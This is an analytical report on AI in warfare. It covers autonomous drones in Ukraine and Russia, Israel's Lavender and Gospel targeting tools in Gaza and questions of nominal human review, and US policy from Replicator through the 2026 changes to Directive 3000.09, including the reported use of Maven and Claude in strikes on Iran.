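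These figures come from people who fly or sell the drones, not from controlled trials. Units may also save guided drones for easier or more valuable targets. A "hit" means the drone landed within a reasonable distance of the object the pilot chose, whether or not the pilot chose correctly.

AI-guided drones were rare at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Public figures for later deliveries of AI-guided drones are harder to find than figures for all drones. CSIS's July 2026 paper *Defining Autonomy* estimates that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, and Kirichenko attributes 70–80% of battlefield casualties to drones. People still steered most of these drones or at least picked their targets, so neither figure shows how common autonomous attacks were.

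### Drones that search for their own targets

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described an attack in which ten quadcopters flew to a set area, with no video or radio link, to attack whatever they found there. He called this "Terminator mode". New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported that the attack took place two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut. People later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

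If the account is accurate, nobody approved those particular targets. But the account comes from one person, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. An earlier Small Wars Journal (2026) article describes the attack as a one-off test. It also reports that Kokhanovskyy wants Ukraine to relax its rules and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. A single test in 2024 is consistent with Bondar's finding in 2025 that fully autonomous weapons were not in regular use.

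There is more physical evidence from Russia's side. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap winged drone, flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It crashed into a wall, and its debris killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, sets out why Ukrainian officials think the drone was choosing its own target:

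- It carried a camera but no antenna for communicating with an operator.
- It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.
- Investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer, which costs a few hundred dollars, with terrain images for navigation.
- Experts who examined the code reported that it showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates wouldn't need an antenna either. The case that the drone selected a target depends mainly on the code, which Ukrainian experts examined. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. Three days before the strike, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у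 Запоріжжі* (Kostenko, 2026) reported a Ukrainian radio specialist's warning that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas in the city on a large scale. Ukrainian officials date the Russian tests there to May.

Investigators believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and that the drone then picks out something there, such as a propane tank. If so, a person chose to attack the petrol station. Whether the drone is autonomous under the American directive depends on what counts as the target. The drone could be semi-autonomous if the target is the petrol station, because it only picked the point to hit, but it is autonomous if the target is whichever tank, vehicle or building the software recognises on arrival. The anti-ship missile that chooses one ship from a group raised the same problem. Neither label would make it lawful to attack a petrol station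 that only civilians were using.

The V2U is another Russian drone that seems to search for targets. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said publicly that it can find and choose targets by itself. *Defining Autonomy* calls the V2U "fully autonomous" and later says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". But it also says that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy aboard the drone itself.

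The paper seems to use two standards. Just before the denial, it describes genuine autonomy as giving a machine a goal and letting it plan the route, find the target and decide how to strike. A drone that follows a programmed route and attacks the first truck it recognises would not meet that standard, but it would meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon, which does not require the machine to plan its own mission. According to the AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, a separate report by Bondar, a co-author of the CSIS paper, claims that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat. The best reading is that Russia has probably used drones that select their own targets, but that nobody has fielded one that can run a whole mission from a general goal.

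Israel's Harpy met the lower standard decades ago by searching for radars. Few civilian objects send out signals like those of an air defence radar, but many trucks and fuel tanks have nothing to do with the war. Whether a drone that looks for trucks or fuel tanks hits a military target therefore depends much more on where people send it.

Ukraine is now testing similar weapons more openly. Kyrylo Budanov and other officials announced plans in April 2026 for combat systems that identify targets independently, according to the OECD's *Ukraine Plans AI-Driven Autonomous Combat Systems for Battlefield Use* (2026). Fedorov, by then defence minister, argued in a May interview in The New York Times' *Enter the killer robots* that "only autonomous weapons" could provide security. He lost the post that summer. Meduza reports that he told the newspaper in July that Ukrainian forces were testing AI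 systems in Crimea that select targets independently. No deaths from those tests were publicly known by late August.

These statements openly revise the aim Bondar described in 2025, which was for people to keep the decision to attack. They are harder to reconcile with the reported ban. The ministry may have exempted tests, or may apply the ban only to interceptors. Otherwise, the tests in Crimea that Fedorov described after leaving office breach the ministry's own rule.

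Autonomous search was still uncommon in 2026. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* describes full autonomy as rare, with most systems keeping an operator in or on the loop. The available evidence suggests that this is due more to technical difficulty than to any rule. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* cites the computing power, new algorithms and long testing that such drones need. That obstacle is shrinking. The Fourth Law has adapted its recognition software to run on very cheap hardware, and Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the Nvidia computer in the Molniya is available through resale markets, although Nvidia does not sell it in Russia.

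### Delta and the decisions before launch

People make many of the decisions in a Ukrainian strike before a pilot sees the target. They often do so using Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, which volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. Delta now combines drone video with satellite images, data from acoustic sensors, reports on jamming and messages that civilians send through chatbots. Units also use it to identify friendly forces and keep their drones out of each other's way, which matters in an army that flies around 400 types of drone. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod.

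Delta is a decision-support system, and people still act on what it displays. CSIS puts the team for a single FPV strike at three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Griselda, one of the programs that feed information into Delta, extracts reports of enemy positions from chat messages and intercepted calls. Its founder estimates that it cuts the human labour by 99%. Operators can then send a drone to the reported position to check it.

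That check becomes more important as drones finish more attacks alone. If a commander sends a searching drone to an area because Delta's map shows Russian vehicles there, the map may be the last thing a person assesses. An old report or a mistranslated call could then lead to an attack without a pilot looking at the target. The crews of Aegis ships face a similar problem when they write targeting rules weeks in advance. Bondar expected in 2025 that software like Delta would soon recommend which targets to attack first. Those recommendations would influence the commander's choice as well as inform it.

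### Does choosing before lock-on keep a person in control?

Supporters of terminal guidance argue that the pilot makes the decision that matters by judging the target and locking on, and that the software only steers. They compare the drone to an artillery shell, which can't be recalled after firing but isn't considered autonomous. They add that a locked-on drone may be safer than a piloted one that loses its link and crashes somewhere unplanned. Horowitz and Scharre likewise stressed the person's decision when they defended the American definition of autonomous weapons.

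The comparison with artillery works best for a parked tank in an empty field, because a locked drone follows a target that moves, while a shell lands where it was aimed. Suppose a drone flying at 100 km/h locks on to a truck from 1 km behind, and the truck is driving away at 64 km/h, the fastest target ZIR System says its software can engage. The drone needs 100 seconds to catch up, and by then the truck has travelled almost 1.8 km, perhaps into a village. A shell fired at the truck's first position would have missed both the truck and the village.

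People near the target can move too. In the 36 seconds a drone takes to cover 1 km, someone walking at 5 km/h covers 50 m, enough to reach a parked vehicle. A soldier may also try to surrender. With a working link, the pilot could see this and perhaps break off the attack. Once jamming cuts the link, only the software could react, and tracking software of the kind CSIS describes is designed to follow a target's outline, not to detect raised hands. The same attack can be described in different ways. Bondar concludes that people still make the decisions to engage, but also describes a locked drone as continuing "without a human in the loop".

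The pilot may not judge the target carefully before locking on. FPV drones often send poor analogue video, and recognition software may mark something the pilot can barely make out. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, Martyshchenko's October 2026 report on Ukrainian forces, quotes a user who praised the software for this. The user said that you might not even see the target, while the AI sees it from a kilometre away and puts a square on it. A pilot who locks on to the square when the target is barely visible is approving the software's judgement, which is close to nominal review.

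When FPV drone pilots defer to the machine, they endanger civilians more than their unit's own success. A unit has good reason to reward a pilot who spots that a marked tank is an inflatable decoy, because that saves a drone. It has less reason to notice when a pilot wrongly accepts a square around a civilian car, especially if the video cuts out before impact. Andrew Hoskins, a professor who studies AI and war, calls the human-in-the-loop argument "nonsensical" in UNITED24 Media's article because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine, but that is too sweeping for FPV drones.

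The case for less human approval is strongest for interceptor drones. The Cipher Brief argues that in a mass attack, requiring a person to approve every shot could lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under set rules. The target is another drone in the air, so it matters less if the scene changes, though falling debris can still kill people. This use is close to one the Pentagon exempts from senior review and to how navies already use Phalanx.

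For attacks on the ground, the assurance that a person chooses the target has changed in practice, though its wording has not. When recognition worked at 300 m, a drone flying at 100 km/h spent about 11 seconds on its own. At 2 km, it spends 72 seconds. A pilot can truthfully claim to have chosen the target in both cases, but in the second the choice has more than six times as long to become wrong. This is lag, measured against an assurance instead of a binding rule. A ministry could limit it by setting a maximum time or distance between lock-on and impact, or by requiring the drone to abort if its target enters a built-up area. Either limit would make jamming more effective again, because the pilot would have to keep control for longer.

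## Israel's targeting software in Gaza and the rule of human review

By 10 November 2023, five weeks into its war with Hamas in Gaza, Israel had attacked 15,000 targets there, or about 430 a day. In an 11-day operation in 2021 it attacked 1,500, or about 136 a day. *'A mass assassination factory'*, an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, attributed part of the increase to software that finds targets.

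The software proposed targets, but people approved the attacks and dropped the bombs, so rules on autonomous weapons did not apply. Human Rights Watch (2024) classifies Israel's tools as data processing systems that inform military planners. The relevant rule in Gaza covered intelligence work and, according to the Israeli military, requires an analyst to independently examine every target before anyone may attack it.

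Haste in Gaza also had a different cause from haste on warships or in drone attacks. It came mostly from the army's own demand for targets. When a suspected militant is asleep at home, an intelligence officer has hours to check the target.

### From data to strike

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, combines data from separate databases to point analysts to buildings and other structures that may have a military use. The targets it suggests reportedly include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", meaning high-rises and other civilian buildings that Israel attacks to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said the army had once created 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in 2021 the software produced 100 a day.

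*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), a +972 Magazine investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reports that the Lavender software rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. The rating expresses how likely a person is to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Islamic Jihad, a smaller allied group. Officers choose the score above which someone becomes a potential target.

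Human Rights Watch thinks Lavender uses a method called positive unlabelled learning. Engineers give an algorithm data on known militants and on a much larger group whose status they do not know. The algorithm finds features that the known militants share and looks for the same features in everyone else. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of such features, including membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequent changes of phone or address. Civilians who lose their homes in a war also change both. Because the training data contain no confirmed civilians, developers cannot directly measure how often civilians get high scores unless someone checks a sample by hand.

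A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracks the phones of people officers have marked as targets. When a phone enters a chosen place, usually the family home, the tool alerts an officer, who can then propose bombing the house. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses such a tool, but could not confirm its technical details.

Officers next estimated how many civilians were inside, often with a simple model. The military divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used phone activity to estimate what share of each block's residents had stayed. It then multiplied that share by the number of people who lived in the building before the war, so if half the block's residents seemed to have left, a house where ten people had lived was assumed to hold five. If the result was within the permitted limit, the strike could go ahead, sometimes hours after anyone had last located the target.

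### The rule and the officers' accounts

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) describe the rule of human review on a web page they updated in October 2026 (IDF, 2024). The officers who spoke to Abraham described something very different for suspected junior militants.

| Step | The rule, according to the IDF | The officers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the target | A trained analyst independently examines the evidence and may not rely on software alone | After about two weeks of war, they treated a Lavender marking almost as an order |
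| Approve the target | An authorised intelligence officer approves it | The only required check was that the person was a man |
| Assess civilian harm | Officers assess each strike individually | A fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilians applied to every junior militant |
| Estimate who is inside | Officers use all reasonably available information | They relied on the automated estimate and did not watch the house |

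In a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (April 2024), the military called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied that Lavender was a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack, and denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

The last denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The word "database" may be accurate, but a database can hold a score for each person, and analysts who skip the confirmation step can use an unconfirmed list as a target list.

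*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a larger investigation by the New York Times, gives a more mixed picture. The newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped vet, approve or strike targets. Sixteen people described databases, including Lavender, that listed the phone numbers and addresses of suspected militants, which is closer to the IDF's description. But at least eight officers said the amount of checking varied between units. Some officers confirmed a person as a militant only after hearing them talk on the phone about their role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

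The evidence therefore supports the claim that some units skipped the check, but not that all did. All these officers are anonymous, and some may have spoken to both publications. But not all of them were critics of the war. According to GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, Abraham has described two kinds of source, whistleblowers and people who speak openly because they think everything Israel did was justified. A senior officer he calls B. defended the method but still said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". His account of the review is more credible because he wasn't using it to condemn the software.

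Drift from the rule is harder to show, because the IDF's page summarises a standing procedure without giving its text or date. The public statements came in April and June 2024, months after the heaviest bombing. If the procedure already required an independent examination in October 2023, the officers describe a review that was only nominal. They also describe superiors approving the wholesale use of Lavender's lists, not just a habit spreading among busy staff. That resembles the official exception for the Black Hawks over Iraq in 1994 more than Snook's practical drift.

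One detail does fit Snook's account. B. said officers checked more thoroughly at first and stopped after finding the system was right most of the time. The US Army came to trust Patriot's automatic mode in a similar way after the 1991 Gulf War.

### Checking the figures

Four officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, which B. said was a peak. On days when officers ran short of targets, they lowered the required score, and the list grew to include police and civil defence workers. +972 Magazine had earlier reported that Israel estimated Hamas's membership at about 30,000. Unless that estimate was too low, at least 7,000 people on the longest list were not in Hamas, though some may have belonged to Islamic Jihad.

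The 10% error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when analysts manually reviewed several hundred randomly chosen targets and found that Lavender had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases. The same rate across the whole list would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be between about 6.6% and 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

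The minimum score that officers required creates a bigger uncertainty, because lowering it adds people who look less like known militants. The longest list therefore probably had a higher error rate than one made with a stricter score. The check also depended on what analysts counted as a link. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers because "Hamas operative" was defined loosely.

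The 3,700 figure counts people marked, not people killed. B. said that Israel "took out thousands of people" this way but gave no exact number. The officers disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One said it stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. Others said the army approved the use of Lavender's lists only after about two weeks, and that everyone on them went into the tracking system a few weeks later.

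The 20-second figure comes only from B., who was describing his own work. At that rate, reviewing all 37,000 people on the list would take about 206 hours, or about 21 hours each for ten officers. At an hour per person, it would take 37,000 hours, or 37 days for 100 analysts working ten hours a day. An hour is a reasonable allowance, since Kingsley reports that tracing the phones of a building's known pre-war residents could take longer than that. An army that wanted to attack tens of thousands of people within weeks would have needed far more analysts to examine each of them carefully.

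B. said he did "dozens" of these checks a day. Even 60 would have taken only 20 minutes. The check seems to have been short both because officers had other duties and because the army asked for so little. Officers listened for a male or female voice, on the assumption that a woman must be a mistake because neither group has women in its military wing. This could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son or brother. B. said the second case happened often and accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes.

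### Separating the causes of harm

According to the officers, Lavender sometimes mistakenly listed militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of Hamas members.

The model that estimated how many civilians were in a building also made mistakes, because it applied a neighbourhood's average departure rate to every household, while families in wartime crowd together. On 16 November 2023, Israel hit a house in Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. Two surviving brothers told the Times that relatives had since moved in, that 52 people were inside, and that at least 42 of them died. Most of the neighbourhood's residents had left. If 80% had gone, the model would have predicted 16 × 0.2 = 3.2 people in the house. Human Rights Watch found what appeared to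 be data from this system in the source code of the military's evacuation website, including population figures that matched a ten-year-old census.

Hurried reviewers missed some errors and introduced others. In mid-November 2023, Israel tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after last checking his location. He had left, and the strike killed two women. Better software would not have prevented their deaths if nobody had rechecked his location before the attack.

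Israel's military leadership set the limits on expected civilian deaths in a separate decision. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked, it issued an order that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. Kingsley reports how the limits changed.

| Date | Limit |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars | Often no civilians, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more |
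| 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 in each strike |
| 8 October | Up to 500 a day across all strikes |
| 10 October | The military removes the daily limit |
| 5 November | More than 10 needs special permission if the target is low-ranking and poses no imminent threat |
| Late January 2024 | Nearly all such strikes need special permission, except against the most senior Hamas commanders |

Abraham's sources remember the early weeks differently. B. said the limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant fell from 15 to five after the first week, then rose again because the lower limit made it hard to attack anyone whose whole family was at home. Both investigations found that the army sometimes approved strikes on senior commanders even when it expected more than 100 civilians to die.

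The military set the new limit by an explicit order, openly within the army, rather than gradually loosening the old one. The public did not learn of it until the Times published it in December 2024, when the military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. Voters and allies therefore had no chance to object until long after the deadliest months.

The limit can matter much more than the software's errors. One officer, A., gave Abraham the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. Suppose Israel bombs 100 such houses, killing everyone inside, and 10% of the marked men are not militants. The strikes kill 1,010 civilians, 10 of whom are wrongly marked men. With a perfect list, they would still kill 1,000. If the army attacked marked men only when they were alone, the flawed list would lead to 10 civilian deaths. In this example, changing the limit saves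 100 times as many civilians as removing every error from the list.

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, similarly argued in The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because machines were malfunctioning. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* also treats human decisions as central.

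But the software affected how often officers could use the new limit. In previous operations, the air force had gone through 100 to 200 targets a day and run out of worthwhile ones in ten days to three weeks. In 2023 it went through much of its list of vetted targets within days, and automated tools helped officers find more. Permission to kill up to 20 civilians alongside any junior militant would have mattered much less if analysts had known where only a few dozen junior militants lived. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that Israel had used the tools more for speed than for accuracy.

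### The legal defence

The IDF argues that the law of war permits attacking a member of an organised armed group, whatever their rank. Some of its critics agree. A., who condemned the policy on civilian deaths, said that killing a Hamas soldier was clearly permitted, and Human Rights Watch accepts that the law does not forbid attacking a valid military target at home. The dispute is over whether officers properly identified the people they targeted and weighed the expected civilian deaths against the military gain.

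The IDF says that commanders judge each strike individually, using the information they have beforehand, and that the legality of a strike does not depend on its results. An order allowing officers to risk 20 lives does not require them to do so, but A. said that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist". Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that officers might even have read the daily limit of 500 as a quota.

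The argument about prior information also weakened as the war went on, because commanders who kept relying on Israel's model for estimating civilian presence had been told it was unreliable. From November 2023, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned Israel that the model was inaccurate. In November and December, Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to check buildings with drones.

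The officers who defended Lavender made a more practical case. One thought it made no sense to spend an analyst's time on a junior militant and accepted that some strikes would kill the wrong people. B. trusted the statistics more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Anger can distort judgement and software does not feel it, but people still chose the threshold and the number of civilian deaths they would accept, and several officers described a mood of revenge when they did. Human Rights Watch adds that the law presumes a person to be a civilian, whereas Lavender creates a presumption, based on contacts and habits, that the person is a target.

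In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview from September 2026, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found that Lavender violates the law of war. Human Rights Watch had reached a narrower conclusion, that Israel would break the law if its forces harmed civilians by acting on the software's output without enough scrutiny. By that standard, the legality of the strikes depends on what the reviewers did.

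### What Microsoft did

Microsoft enforced a limit that the Israeli military had not set for itself. Human Rights Watch (2025) recounts that in August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft announced a review nine days later. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" some services, including cloud storage and AI services, to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

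Microsoft acted over mass surveillance, which broke its terms of service, not over how analysts reviewed targets. Its action may have had little effect on Unit 8200. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the Guardian's reporting, the unit appears to have moved the calls out of a Dutch data centre within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups asked Microsoft to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military.

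In both this episode and the Air Force's restriction on Patriot, one organization enforced a limit on what another wanted to do. But the Air Force controlled every Patriot battery in the war, while Microsoft controlled only its own servers. Microsoft also learned of the problem from journalists.

### What would show that review was nominal

A twenty-second final check could be reasonable if another analyst had already spent an hour on the same file, as the IDF's description of several stages of approval might suggest. The officers say there was no such earlier check for junior militants. Logs for each target could settle the disagreement if they recorded who opened the underlying intelligence at every stage and for how long.

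The share of names that officers rejected would show more about how carefully they checked than the time they spent on each one. If 10% of the people on a list are wrongly marked, careful reviewers should reject something like 100 in every 1,000. A unit that rejected almost nobody, or only women, was not checking for the errors the army knew about. At that error rate, the chance that 50 randomly chosen names contain no error is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so an officer who approved 50 such names in a day without rejecting any almost certainly approved a wrong one. The military could also test its reviewers by adding files it knew to be wrong and counting how many they caught.

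Paperwork alone would not help much, because an approval looks the same no matter how briefly the officer checked the target. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

To establish drift, outsiders would also need the written procedure from September 2023 and any later order that approved the use of Lavender's lists. Internal papers could show when leaders knew of the problem. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Washington Post, reports that senior Israeli officers argued over whether the software's recommendations received enough scrutiny. By December 2024 a military panel was investigating hundreds of strikes, but prosecutors had charged no one.

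In earlier wars, intelligence officers listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn whom it had killed. Abraham's sources said the army dropped this step, to save time, for men the software had marked as junior militants. For those strikes, the military may never have recorded whether the dead man was the one on the list or belonged to Hamas at all.

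## American practice from Replicator to the 2026 rewrite of the rules

In August 2023, seven months after approving the new text of Directive 3000.09, Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years. The rule was in place before the systems, and any Replicator weapon that could choose its own targets needed senior review unless an exemption covered it. Outsiders cannot tell whether any went through that review. DefenseScoop (2023) reported in October that officials would not discuss which weapons it covered.

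A new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, replaced Replicator in late 2025. CSIS gives its initial budget as $225 million and the Pentagon's request for the 2027 fiscal year as roughly $54 billion, or 240 times as much. In 2026 the government began to change its rules, usually after forces were already using the systems the rules covered.

| Date | Event | What moved first |
|---|---|---|
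| August 2023 | Hicks announces Replicator | The rule, which Hicks had reissued in January |
| January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders faster adoption of AI | The order, ahead of many of the systems it calls for |
| February 2026 | US forces begin using AI tools in a war with Iran | The systems |
| April 2026 | The Pentagon approves a new targeting doctrine | The systems |
| June 2026 | President Trump orders an update of Directive 3000.09 | The systems |
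| September 2026 | Hegseth announces an Autonomous Warfare Command | The command, with no updated directive in public |

### The January memo and human judgement

Hegseth signed a memo on 9 January 2026 setting out an AI strategy for the "Department of War" (the Pentagon's secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service). Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement. The organisation pointed to the priority Hegseth gave to rapid adoption, which it thought would violate that requirement.

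The memo's public text does not support this reading. Its six pages (Department of War, 2026) do not mention Directive 3000.09 or human judgement, and nothing in them cancels either. Later events also count against the reading, since in June Trump ordered an update of the directive and a Pentagon official cited it as current policy. The memo has a classified annex, so outsiders can't rule out a secret change, but the Pentagon would have had to brief Congress on it within 30 days.

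Other passages are more concerning. Hegseth told the under secretary for research and engineering to create a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, so the board might claim it can waive the directive's requirements. The same under secretary is one of the officials who review autonomous weapons, but under the directive only the deputy secretary can waive that review. Hegseth did not say which procedure would prevail.

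Hegseth also listed testing and certification among possible "blockers" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He directed staff to bring existing AI policy into line with the memo and to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

Congress has set a much slower timetable for checking such models. The Pentagon has until June 2027 to finish a standard framework for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence law (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). If everyone keeps to schedule, troops will have used several generations of models by then. The law's definition of a major system also leaves out any with fewer than 500 users a year, and those could include some of the most powerful.

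In the memo, Hegseth ordered measurements of how fast units deploy AI, how much they use it and how it affects missions, but not of how carefully people check what the software proposes. He therefore left the rule on human judgement in place while giving staff strong reasons to spend less time exercising that judgement, which makes review in name only more likely.

### Maven, Claude and the war with Iran

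The United States began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign called Operation Epic Fury. By 5 March its forces had hit more than 2,000 targets, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Central Command, which ran the campaign, said it was using several AI tools to manage the data.

One was the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that displays intelligence on a digital map and helps staff manage targets. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites media reports that Maven was key to the campaign's pace. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says that Claude, Anthropic's commercial language model, reportedly helped orchestrate the first day's attacks.

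A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and more than twice Israel's average daily rate in Gaza in the autumn of 2023. Planners could have prepared the opening list over many months, so this rate doesn't show how quickly anyone approved targets. The next five days or so are a better guide to the pace of work under pressure. Forces hit at least 1,000 more targets in that time, or roughly 200 a day.

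In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said planners once asked software how to attack a target they had already chosen. Now they also ask it which targets are the right ones and which weapons to use, and then have it put the attacks together. On a conventional planning staff, many specialists check each other's work. Software may consider the same factors, but Clark thought it almost impossible to understand how it reaches a decision.

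On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. CBS News reports that the United States was likely responsible. NOTUS describes the strike as a mistake in which reportedly outdated data labeled the school a military facility. If so, the error was in the records before any AI model used them, and a human planner using the same records could have made it too. Software might still have contributed by putting the old entry on a target list before anyone compared it with recent images. It is not publicly known whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, or what the person who approved the strike had checked.

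Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The school strike would be an example if records showed that reviewers had too little time to check the target. But if they had enough time and trusted an old database, slowing the software down would not have helped.

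Every regional command was already using Maven, but the Pentagon moved to make it a permanent program only after these strikes. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported on 21 March that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg was making it a "program of record", which brings stable funding.

In April the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that could give AI a larger role in designating targets, according to internal documents that Bloomberg had seen by late June (Amoussou, 2026, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*). The timing suggests that doctrine was catching up with practice, though staff may have drafted the change before the war. Like Israel's order on civilian deaths, it was an explicit decision that the public learned of later, so it was neither gradual drift nor an open revision.

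The new doctrine may also contain stricter rules. The *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) announced that U.S. Air Force targeting doctrine now incorporates changes from the joint version, including 50 revised definitions. The Air Force also added requirements for reducing and responding to civilian harm.

### Trump's order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) gives the full text. The memorandum rescinded President Biden's national security memorandum on AI. It also gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, called the memorandum a sweeping revision of Biden-era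 guardrails.

Trump told Hegseth to update the directive but did not tell him to loosen it. The update must keep pace with AI, ensure "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and fit the memorandum's general policy. Under that policy, agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but they must also test their AI systems and make them reliable and controllable.

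The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". A commander who reviewed a drone's strikes every evening and then adjusted its settings might meet that definition without being able to stop an individual attack. The memorandum mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it.

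The yearly review could matter more than the first update. The Pentagon took just over ten years to revise the 2012 text, while weapons changed a great deal. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date in six months, so even a yearly review might lag behind. Yearly reviews would also give officials a regular opportunity to relax the rules. Under Hacker's framework, easier formal change should produce more revision and less drift. Outsiders will see those revisions only if the Pentagon publishes each version.

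A search of the web and news on 6 December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no updated directive and no reliable report that the Pentagon had issued one. The January 2023 text was still the latest public version. Hegseth may have missed the deadline, or the Pentagon may have issued a new text without publishing it.

### "Always in the loop"

In June a Pentagon official told NOTUS that, according to Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous systems. The directive contains no such statement and sets out how officials may approve weapons that attack without further action by an operator.

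Basumallik and colleagues quote a Congressional Research Service example in which a person assesses the setting and then deploys a weapon that operates autonomously. That person would satisfy the directive but be out of the loop in the usual sense. A sailor watching Phalanx in automatic mode is only on the loop. The official's claim holds only if switching a weapon on counts as being "in the loop".

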